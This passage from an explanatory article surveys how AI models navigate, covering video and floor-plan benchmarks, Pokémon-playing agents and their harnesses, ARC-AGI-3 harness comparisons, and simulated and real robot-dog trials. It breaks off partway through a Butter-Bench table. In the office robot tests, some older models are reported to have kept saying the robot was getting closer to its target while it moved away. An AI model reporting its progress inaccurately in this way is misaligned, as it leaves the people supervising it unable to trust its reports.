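| Direction | 83% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Distance | 83% | 37% | 32% | 33% |
| Sketch map | 97% | 33% | 33% | 47% |
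| Retrace route | not tested | 7% | 24% | 28% |
| Find shortcut | not tested | 6% | 26% | 27% |

The three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored close to chance from first-person video. Maps made retracing and shortcuts easier, and text made the sketch map easier. But GPT-4o's estimates of direction were close to chance in every version, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. People found the text grids harder than the images, scoring between 67% and 77% on them, but still did well above the models on direction and distance.

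Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models could read the inputs well enough but lacked spatial cognition. Their own check on the video gives reason to doubt that the models could read it well enough. They showed GPT-4o two consecutive frames and asked whether the move between them was forward, left, right or none, and it was right 59% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get ten moves in a row right about once in 190 attempts, and the walkthroughs had between 61 and 240 frames. Misread moves alone could have ruined its estimates from first-person video.

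### What newer models score

SPACE tested models from 2024. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 14 skills that a robot needs, including path planning and judging relative direction. GPT-5 was the best model, scoring 52%, while people scored 89%. The researchers attributed 55% of GPT-4o's errors to perception alone and 22% to reasoning alone. Models often failed to keep a single coordinate frame. GPT-5's score rose by 9 points with outside tools that drew trajectories on the images, located objects and built a three-dimensional record of the scene.

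Mahendran, King and colleagues (2026), in *KilometerVision*, moved the test to real city streets. They took 235 walking-tour videos from YouTube and matched the frames to Google's street imagery to get the camera's position and direction. The questions cover clips of up to ten minutes, about a kilometre of walking. In the compass task, for example, the model learns which way the camera points at the start and has to say which way it points at the end. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, and found that they relied almost entirely on recognising images and matching text, with little sign of path integration. (Orientation scores from walks through a simulated Hong Kong come later.)

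Models from late 2026 are much better at recognising motion, at least the motion of other things. In *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), which also uses video from smart glasses, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised how an object was moving in 91% of 394 comparisons. It was right only 67% of the time about whether the same object was becoming more or less of an obstacle to the wearer. That judgement depends on where the wearer is going, but the benchmark has no questions about the wearer's own path, so its results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would still mistake a head turn for a zigzag.

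### Losing the place on a drawn line

Models can lose their place on a path even in a still image. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked six models to follow a wire across a picture of a circuit and list the coloured dots along it in order. All the wires were the same colour and none crossed. Gemini 3 Flash got the whole sequence right for 77% of the wires, GPT-5.4 for 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 13%.

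Cumulative accuracy, the share of attempts with no mistake up to a given dot, fell as the models moved along the wire. Depending on the model, 40–54% of errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire, switched to a nearby one and followed it. This resembles the taxi model that slipped to another intersection and kept making turns that were legal there.

The researchers varied how close the competing path was by drawing a single spiral with eight dots and changing how tightly it was wound, while keeping its length the same. On loosely wound spirals, GPT-5.4 got 95% right and Gemini 3 Flash 96%. The table shows cumulative accuracy on the tightest spirals.

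| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 6 dots | 8 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 97% | 91% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 75% | 48% | 22% | 20% |

The models' accuracy levels off at the end because each of the eight colours appears once, so a model that gets the first seven right has only one colour left.

These figures come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's score on the tightest spirals rose by 55.5 points, but most of the other models gained little. GPT-5.4 also used about seven times as much reasoning on tight spirals as on loose ones. It followed the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but on tight ones it tried to reconstruct the spiral as a set of rings and work out the order from those. Explicit instructions for tracing a line hardly helped the models, although they could write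 good instructions themselves.

In a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe could always read the colour of the current dot. Adding two nearby lines reduced the probe's accuracy for the next dot from 57% to 37%. The model therefore still represented its current place on the line but represented where the line went next less well.

In *TraversalBench*, Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026) found that accuracy held steady until a line first crossed itself, then dropped sharply.

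### Why floor plans are easier

One model has matched people on a visual test of spatial layout. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, although people did only 12 of the apartments. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

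The score depends mainly on which rooms connect. Half of it is the overlap between the room-to-room connections in the drawn plan and the real ones, and another fifth depends on how many doors each room has. The number of rooms, the number of doors and the density of connections make up most of the rest, and orientation counts for 5%. The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a plan with left and right swapped throughout can still get full marks, even though a navigator who swaps left and right can't reach the destination.

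The task also differs from following one's own path. The photographs don't record a walk, so the agent has no series of turns to add up. It can compare any two of them in any order, and a doorway or piece of furniture that appears in both shows directly how two rooms connect. If the agent misjudges one doorway, the connections elsewhere in the plan can still be right, whereas one misread turn in dead reckoning rotates the rest of the path.

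Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on SAW-Bench but did no better than a random plan on Blueprint-Bench 2, so a model can lead in one of the two abilities and do very poorly in the other. Models are improving quickly at floor plans, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.386 on Blueprint-Bench 2. SAW-Bench's published scores don't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6, which may read head turns better than the models it tested.

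## Keeping notes and maps in video games

Most of the tests so far lasted no more than a few hundred moves. Finishing a long video game takes tens of thousands of moves, far more than fit in a model's context window, so the model's knowledge of the game depends on what it or its harness writes down.

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game from 1996, and its near-twin Pokémon Blue became the best-known test. Much of the game consists of finding the way through towns, caves and multi-storey buildings, one tile at a time. The player also collects creatures and fights battles with them. To win, the player must earn eight badges, cross a last cave called Victory Road and beat the final opponents.

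Anthropic started the trend in early 2025 with a live stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, the project's developer, David Hershey, says he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue.

### What each harness supplied

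Anthropic's *Visible extended thinking* reports that Claude started with a basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and commands to press buttons and move around the screen. According to the news site Futurism, Claude's harness could also read the player's coordinates from the game's memory. Even so, Claude once kept trying to walk through a rock wall that it could have walked around.

Zhang's harness supplied much more. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, the harness read each tile's type from the game's memory because Gemini struggled to read the screen. It also kept a text map of the explored area, counted visits to each tile and marked exits to other maps. The table compares the two harnesses in spring 2025.

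| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates from game memory | Coordinates from game memory |
| Nearby ground | Numbered grid over the screenshot | Tiles labelled as ground, water, grass and so on |
| Map of explored ground | None | Text map that filled in as the player explored |
| Reaching a chosen spot | Automatic, but only for spots on the screen | A second copy of Gemini planned routes across the explored map |
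| Long-term memory | Claude's own notes | Summaries every 100 turns and a list of goals |

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions (68,000 against 215,000). It concludes that the models' harnesses differed too much to show which model was better. With only a basic harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the game's first room.

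Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the harness during that run. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a harness that stayed the same throughout, took 406.5 hours. Gemini played about as well when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, so it was working mostly from text, with its position and map supplied, much like the models in the text mazes.

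Gemini still got lost in some of the same ways. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model had trouble when the goal looked close but the only route to it began with a detour. On one floor of the Rocket Hideout, a maze of tiles that push the player along, the stairs and an item lay to the south, but the player had to take a longer route to reach them. The pathfinding copy of Gemini solved this floor in one attempt when the harness prompted it for the whole route. Its only instructions were to simulate a search algorithm in its reasoning and check the result against the map, and it usually found paths of up to 50 moves.

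Google informally observed that once Gemini's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

### Four days around a gym

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, another LessWrong post, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 played in late 2025 with less help than this. Claude needed to enter a gym, a building where the player fights for a badge. A small tree blocked the way, and the player had to remove it with a move called Cut. The tree was in plain view, but Claude was looking for an open path and walked past it.

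Claude then spent about four days, or 8,000 steps of reasoning, walking in a circle around the top of the gym. It had identified Cut as part of the solution. It tried to walk through solid walls and to cut through the gym's roof.

Claude eventually gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, where it got stuck again. The only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, but it believed its goal was to the right. It visited that spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. This took about 9,000 steps. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost immediately.

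Claude misread the picture and had no good record of what it had already tried. It probably knew its coordinates all along, so this wasn't a failure of dead reckoning. According to the post, Opus 4.5 could seem to remember roughly the last 15 minutes of play and relied on its notes for anything older. Four days contain nearly 400 such 15-minute periods. A map with visit counts like Gemini's would have shown Claude that it was circling the same tiles, but it might have kept circling anyway, as the models in MazeEval did even with a full list of their moves.

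Claude did worse later in the run. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a follow-up post, reports that Claude needed about 50,000 steps to get through an office tower because it kept overlooking a key on the floor. A mansion where switches open and close barriers took 112,000 steps, because Claude couldn't work out which switch affected which barrier and kept writing mistakes in its notes. At 230,000 steps, Claude was stuck in Victory Road, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*.

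### Notes that preserve a mistake

Claude's note-taking had improved considerably by then. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its memory as a transcript, recording what characters said instead of what mattered. According to the posts on the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 read its notes and could usually repeat any route it had written down.

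This made the model dependent on the accuracy of its notes. A single false assumption in them could hold it up for days. *Gemini 2.5* calls the same problem context poisoning, in which a false belief gets into the goals and summaries and the model reads it back as fact. Gemini spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in a remake of the game.

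Code that a model writes for itself can fail in the same way. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from a later Gemini run in a modified version of Pokémon Yellow. Gemini was trying to fly to a power plant, so it wrote a small tool to pick the destination from a menu and left itself a note to trust the tool's output.

Gemini then called the tool in the wrong format, so the tool never ran and the harness pressed "down" each time instead. Gemini took the moving cursor as a sign that the tool worked, and it sent the same call 842 times. The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It ended when the cursor had passed every town on the list and returned to the first, and Gemini noticed that the power plant wasn't listed. During the loop, Gemini never compared what the tool should have done with what the game showed.

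### Finishing with less help

Later models finished Pokémon games faster, with simpler harnesses, or both.

| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Labelled map, pathfinder, helper for boulder puzzles | Finished in 813 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Map of explored ground, route planner, map markers | Finished in 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Marked tiles, on-screen navigation, notes | Stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps |
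| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | The same, plus a zoom tool and saved screenshots | Finished in May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots, with no map or game data | Finished |

GPT-5.1 took 108 hours on Pokémon Crystal, only about three times as long as a person takes, and Crystal is a longer game than Red or Blue. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* attributes much of this speed to the map. The prompts told GPT-5.1 to explore everything first, so it nearly always had a text map of its surroundings and rarely had to read the picture.

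Opus 4.7 succeeded mainly because it could see better. In Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto switches, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 either couldn't make out the switches or mistook them for decoration. Opus 4.7 saw them without the zoom tool. It could also queue more button presses per step than earlier models, so its step count isn't comparable with theirs. By then, Hershey had removed some of the help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first.

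Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game with a vision-only harness. Neither model needed a map like the one Gemini relied on to finish Pokémon Blue a year earlier.

They may have memorised the game's layout, though, because the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs. qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* accepts that the Fable 5 result is real but argues that vision alone probably didn't produce it. According to qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. Memorised knowledge also helped in 2025, when Gemini knew that the way out of one city was past a tree on its east side. A model that knows where the exit is can make progress even with a poor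 record of its path.

Karten and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the first part of Pokémon Emerald. Their minimal harness supplied the screen and a text map of nearby tiles that included the player's position and heading, but no notes or tools. Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of 31 milestones with this harness, at a median cost of $215. When the model could also write and revise its own notes, tools and instructions, it reached all of them for $130. So a strong model that was always given its position and heading needed little else to get through this part of the game, and its own notes and tools mostly reduced the cost.

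The navigation programs the model wrote improved during the run. At first, the best program's routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible, but the excess soon fell below 10%. The weakest model, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness and at most 13% when it had to maintain its own notes and tools.

The model can also matter more than the harness. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns before it got past a lighthouse, because it relied on false assumptions. Gemini 3 Pro, with the same harness, also avoided the pits in the floor at first, but after trying everything else, it stepped into one and cleared the lighthouse.

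### ARC-AGI-3: games without a walkthrough

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of general reasoning, designed 135 turn-based puzzle games for ARC-AGI-3 to rule out memorised solutions. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. People can solve every game. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

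Buntz (2026) writes in the magazine R&D World that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

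| Reasoning setting | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline gap of 37 points is close to the true gap at the maximum setting and smaller than the gap at every other setting. The setting made little difference with preserved reasoning but a large difference with notes only, probably because the model then had to work out more of the game again on every turn. Preserved reasoning was also cheaper at every setting. At the maximum, the games cost about $17,300 with it and $26,100 without it.

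### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand. In a game called wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This note shows the turn number, the player's complete pose (coordinates and heading), and that the player is carrying nothing. This format is nearly the same as the line-by-line record that helps models follow written moves on a grid.

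The update rule needs the coordinates and heading for the next move. The load probably affects what the player can do next. The turn number marks which entry is current, which should reduce the risk of stale binding.

Other notes record things unrelated to position. In a game about mechanisms that extend and retract, one line lists the order of changes to make: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another lists the screen coordinates of the buttons that make each change. Together these notes cover the current state, the plan and the controls, but they leave out most of the reasoning. A model that reads "retract10 to2" in its notes has the instruction but may not have the reason for it, so it has to work out the reason again if the result is unexpected.

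### A maze solver and a state checker

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. The model built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program called maze_solver.py, then added one for combat and another that modelled how the patrols move.

It also wrote sync_state.py, which compared its predictions with what the game showed. Suppose the program records the player at (24,20), facing west, and the model orders three steps forward. The program predicts that the player will end up at (21,20). If the next frame shows the player at (22,20), something blocked the last step, and the model has to find out what before it plans further. Without the check, every later prediction would be one cell off.

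Robots combine dead reckoning with localisation in the same way. Gemini did not check its predictions when it relied on its menu tool for 1,003 turns. The Schema harness that GPT-6 Astra used in the 256-room maze world checked predictions automatically, whereas here the model wrote the check itself.

### How much of the gap is lost memory

The gap between 62.7% and 98.6% can't come from the model itself, because GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both of the main harnesses. The harnesses differ in what the model can still use from earlier turns, so lost information explains most or all of the gap. The comparison doesn't show which lost information is responsible.

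Hidden reasoning may not account for most of the gap, which was still 61.5 points with reasoning set to "none", when the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. The way the harness handled older history could explain this. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning and also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, the threefold gain mentioned earlier. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

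Earlier models had weaknesses besides memory. With the official harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain from a better model is larger than the gain from the better harness at Astra's maximum setting.

The games also test much more than navigation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded runs of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not the rule behind it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to turn the container correctly and then dip it to copy a target pattern.

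In another game, Opus beat the first level with the wrong theory that clicking teleported its character to the chosen spot. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered. These models failed because they had the wrong idea of the game, not because they lost their position. A better memory would have preserved that idea too.

The result shows that a strong model can lose much of its ability when the harness discards what it has worked out. But preserving the reasoning helps with rules, goals, plans and position together, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra lost track of where it was. A cleaner test would change only one item, for example by giving the model its exact position and direction on every turn in the standard harness.

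### Does the harness's help count?

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a sceptical view. On this view, a test of a model should measure what it does with the same simple interface as every other model. ARC Prize partly agrees, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games with the standard harness, which leaves the model to decide what is worth remembering. It also notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together.

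Some followers of the Pokémon runs made the same argument earlier. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* calls Claude's run the best test of the underlying model because the other projects gave more help. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes a reply to the charge of cheating from Zhang, whose harness gave Gemini that help. Zhang wrote on the stream's page that the project was still in development.

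OpenAI argues that no test measures a model by itself. The official harness also involved choices, including deleting the model's thoughts after every move. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, keep it. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but people wouldn't judge that person's intelligence by the result.

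This is a good argument for counting the 99.9%, but not for every use of the number. OpenAI's launch table shows 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, GPT-6 Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. The other two figures match those models' official-harness scores, so the row makes GPT-6 Astra's lead look larger than it was. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' own harness, according to the company's *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. If that score covers the same games as the official 30.2%, most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in OpenAI's table came from the harness.

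It is probably fairest to assign credit according to where the information came from. Preserved reasoning and a maze solver the model wrote both come from the model itself, so a model that does better with them is still using its own understanding. Tile labels read from a game's memory, however, give the model information it would otherwise have had to get from the screen. Karten and colleagues defend their text map by arguing that a person can read the same facts off the screen. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but a model that plays well with the map hasn't shown that it could find its position from the picture.

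This matters outside games because any harness can store a model's reasoning, but a robot in an office can't read its coordinates from game memory.

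## Steering a robot dog through rooms and corridors

A game can give a model its coordinates, but a model steering a robot has to work out the robot's position from its camera, its other sensors and the commands the model has sent. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic, whose hallway loop every model failed, ran most of their trials in a simulator, where they could give many models the same tasks and add one piece of information at a time.

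The simulated robot was also a Unitree Go2. It has 12 powered joints, and controlling them directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second. A language model answering without extended reasoning produces only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. For the navigation tests, the researchers therefore left the walking to a gait policy, a separate neural network already trained to turn steering commands into leg movements. The language model sent the policy a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed, and every so often it received one image from a forward-facing camera.

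In principle, steering commands like these are enough for dead reckoning. A command to turn at 45° per second for two seconds should turn the robot 90°, and a command to walk at half a metre per second for six seconds should move it 3 metres. But the robot may turn less than commanded if its feet slip.

### Eleven tasks and one score

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| find_x | Find a table marked with a blue X, about 7.6 metres away, and walk up to it |
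| visual_search | Find a red sphere hidden behind obstacles in a 12 by 12 metre arena |
| color_sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| return_home | Follow markers to a goal, then walk back after they vanish |
| procedural_maze | Get through a newly generated maze using only the camera |
| invisible_walls | Reach a visible goal when unseen walls block the direct way |
| obstacle_course | Pass through gaps of different widths |
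| oneshot_course | Plan a whole walk from an overhead map, with no camera |
| drift_detection | Patrol four points while an error creeps into the commands |
| turn_correction | Notice that a turn fell short and complete it |
| explore_report | Wander through an arena, then answer questions about its layout |

The researchers scored each of the eleven tasks on success or partial progress and combined the scores into a composite from 0 to 100. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 54.

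| Model | Reasoning allowed | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Maximum | 54.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 20,000 tokens | 49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Low | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None, up to 20,000 tokens, or maximum | 37.8 to 40.4 |

Among the Claude models, Opus 4.5 scored clearly higher than Opus 4.1, and Mythos Preview clearly higher than Opus 4.7. The composite score hardly changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, but scores on some single tasks did. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points more than Opus 4.6 on turn_correction and 11 more on return_home, while its score on invisible_walls fell from 15% to 3%. Berman and colleagues think that Opus 4.7 became better at correcting itself from what it sees and worse at replanning around what it can't see. They may be right, but they list 100 trials for each model and condition in this suite. If those trials cover all eleven tasks,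 each task had only about nine, and a change of ten or twenty points on one task could be due to chance.

### Four of the tasks in detail

In return_home, the robot follows coloured markers along a winding path to a goal. The markers then disappear, and the model has to bring the robot back to the start from memory. The task is similar to triangle completion, the standard test of path integration in people.

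Suppose the robot walked 4 metres north, 3 metres east and 4 metres north. It is now 3 metres east and 8 metres north of its start, facing north. It can go straight home by turning 159° to the left and walking 8.5 metres, or retrace its path by turning round, walking 4 metres, turning right and walking 3, then turning left and walking 4. Both routes depend on the model's record of the outward turns. If the first right turn was really 80° and the model recorded 90°, the straight route ends about 0.7 metres from the start. The camera helps less than it did on the way out, because it now shows what was behind the robot then.

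In drift_detection, the robot patrols four points in a loop while the simulator corrupts its commands without notice. The corruption is systematic, so the error accumulates. Suppose the robot veers 1° to the right for every metre it walks. After a 10-metre leg that should be straight, it is 0.9 metres off its line and faces 10° too far right. After four such legs, its heading is off by 40° unless the model has corrected it.

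A model that can see the next point can aim at it again whenever the robot strays. To compensate properly, it has to work out that the error is constant and steer slightly left all the time. That requires comparing the expected result of each command with the actual one. GPT-6 Astra made this comparison in the ARC-AGI-3 games with a program it had written for the purpose. The model steering the robot dog has only the camera image to judge the actual result by.

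In the third task, oneshot_course, the model uses an overhead map to plan an open-loop walk down an L-shaped hallway. Reading the map is probably easy, since an L has one corner. Turning the map into commands that work the first time on this particular robot is harder. If each leg is 6 metres long, the corridor is 1.5 metres wide, and the robot turns 10% less than commanded, it leaves the corner 9° off course. It would be 0.94 metres from the centre line by the end of the second leg, so it hits the wall before then.

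Models mostly struggled on the first attempt, but every model improved with practice runs on the same course. Mythos Preview did well after one run, Opus improved gradually over several, and smaller models also learned the course eventually.

On a longer and harder course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a specific sequence and are not yet general planners. But learning a specific sequence should also have been enough for the hard course, as long as the robot responds the same way each time. A model could find the command where the robot first goes wrong, fix it, and move on to the next mistake, and twenty runs would cover quite a long route. So the models either didn't debug their plans this way or couldn't tell from the practice runs which command was at fault.

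The maze task, procedural_maze, is closed-loop. The model gets no map, and unlike in the text mazes, the harness doesn't supply the robot's position or list the openings. The model has to spot an opening at the edge of an image, turn the robot to face it, and recognise a junction when the robot returns to it from another side. The junction looks different from there, and a model that has lost its heading has no good way to match the two views. Berman and colleagues say that a chat model with no robotics training can, on a good run, slowly walk the robot through a maze, using tools it writes and downloads itself.

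### A heading in degrees

The researchers then tried giving the models extra help with perception.

| Aid | What it adds | Effect on the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Crosshair | A green cross at the centre of the camera image | Close to none |
| Depth overlay | Transparent colours that show how far away things are | Close to none, slightly harmful for the stronger models |
| Third-person camera | A view from behind and above the robot, replacing the forward view | −3.6 points for Opus 4.6, +5.8 for Opus 4.7, +10.7 for Mythos Preview |
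| Compass | The robot's heading in degrees, as text next to each image | A gain in every configuration |

The compass was the simplest of the four and the most useful by a clear margin. It contains no information about walls, obstacles or the goal.

Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly need better orientation, not a different view of the scene. The results for the third-person camera fit that conclusion. This camera shows the robot among its surroundings, which probably makes the robot's direction easier to see. It helped on tasks where a model has to track its own position over time, such as color_sequence and drift_detection, but it hurt every model except Mythos Preview on turn_correction, where the forward view matters.

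A test with a robotic arm had a similar result. The model could move a small red cross over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was under it and how far away it was. With this cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects, which contain much of the same information spread over the whole image, made little difference. In both settings, the useful aid was a short, exact measurement.

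The compass may help because the models misjudge from the images how far the robot has turned, much as the models that watched video from smart glasses mistook head turns for changes of path. Or the models may recognize each turn but fail to keep a running total. A compass fixes either problem, so the result doesn't show which one the models have. Each new reading also corrects any earlier mistake about direction, as an instruction to "face north" would on a grid.

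A compass gives the robot's exact heading but not its position, so a model in return_home still has to work out how far the robot walked on each leg. This is easier than tracking direction, since mistakes in distance don't grow. The researchers say the main bottleneck is keeping track of where the robot is, but their evidence is strongest for direction because they had no aid that supplied only the position.

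Poor image perception is less likely to explain the newer models' navigation errors. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models did better, so they had been getting little precise information from the images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, which means they were using details the descriptions left out.

### Why more reasoning mostly didn't help

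Opus 4.6's scores varied by at most 2.6 points between no reasoning, a reasoning budget of 20,000 tokens, and reasoning with no limit. Opus 4.7's scores varied by at most 4 points. Almost every model that offered a low setting, in which the model decides how much to think but keeps it short, scored worst on that setting.

For direct control of the robot's legs, Berman and colleagues suggest that extra planning helps but slows the robot's reactions. On the navigation tasks, there is a more basic reason to expect little gain from longer reasoning, which is that it can only use what is in the context. If a model misjudged a turn ten images ago and wrote down the wrong direction, a longer chain of thought starts from the same wrong record. A compass reading adds the robot's actual direction to the context.

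Mythos Preview was the exception, gaining nearly 14 points between the low and maximum reasoning settings, about as much as a good perceptual aid added. The images must therefore contain some of the information that the aids supply. Two overlapping images from before and after a turn show how far the robot turned, and a strong enough model might work this out given time. The researchers found no strong evidence that reasoning changed how the models used the aids.

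Extra reasoning also takes time that a physical robot may not have. Without reasoning, the models usually took 5 to 15 seconds on a turn with one or two images. With reasoning set to high, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and sometimes up to three minutes. A robot that keeps walking at half a metre per second covers 7.5 metres during a 15-second wait for the next decision.

In the arm experiments, Berman and colleagues also tested memory by deleting all but the first ten turns and the last six or twelve from the record. Most models did about as well as before, some did better, and only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse. They conclude that the models rely far more on the last few steps than on anything built up over a whole run. That works for an arm, because a current image shows most of what matters, but it would work badly in return_home, where the way back depends on every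 turn since the start. They didn't try the deletion on the navigation tasks.

### The same robot in a real office

In the find_x test on the physical Go2, the robot started about 7.6 metres from an overturned table, facing away, and had to come within a metre of it. All the models turned the robot until the table came into view and then set off. Many stopped too early, as in the HumanCLAW tests with simulated human bodies. Older models let the robot drift off course and past the table, and some kept reporting that it was getting closer while it was moving away. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging towards the table's reflection in a glass door, but the researchers stopped it in time.

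Opus 4.6 sometimes used the crosshair well on the physical robot. Walking down a hallway, it inferred from the hallway's drift to the left of the crosshair that it was facing too far right, and corrected its heading. On another run, it judged that a small trash can slightly left of the crosshair was out of the way, but the robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

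An object can be off-centre in the image and still be in the robot's way. If it is 1.5 metres ahead and 5° to the left, it is only 13 centimetres from the centre line of the robot's path. A robot 30 centimetres wide extends 15 centimetres to each side of that line, so it will hit the object. The model has to convert the object's angle in the image into a distance from that line. The crosshair doesn't help with this because it only marks the image's centre.

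The depth overlay didn't help much either. Opus 4.6 wrote about the colours and what they meant, but at a corner with plants and a water cooler it turned the robot towards the obstacles instead of the open space.

Those runs help explain why no model managed the loop around the office hallways, with any harness or extra help. With a heading in degrees, a model could tell that the robot had turned too far, or that it hadn't yet turned into the corridor the model claimed it was in. The heading wouldn't help a model notice an opening as the robot walked past it. The researchers don't say whether the compass was among the advantages they tried in the office. They describe the loop as an informal test, so it gives no failure rate, but even a fairly capable navigator would often fail it. If a loop has four corners and a model takes each one correctly 70% of the time, it completes the loop on about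 one run in four.

### Passing the butter

In an earlier test, *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs had six language models control a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and built-in SLAM software, which maps the surroundings and tracks the robot's position. The model chose one action at a time. It could drive a distance, rotate by an angle, take a photo, look at the map with a grid drawn over it, or send the robot to a pair of coordinates. The harness also sent the model camera images and an up-to-date map at the start and end of each movement.

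The overall job was to bring someone the butter. The researchers split it into five subtasks and added the complete delivery as a sixth:

- **Search:** drive from the charging dock to the exit of the home and find the delivered packages.
- **Infer:** work out from the labels which package holds the butter.
- **Absence:** notice that the user has left the spot marked on the map, and ask where they are.
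- **Wait:** stay until the user confirms taking the butter.
- **Plan:** cross the home in moves of at most 4 metres each.
- **Full delivery:** do the whole job in 15 minutes, without the 4-metre limit.

Each model tried each task five times.

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Full delivery | Average |
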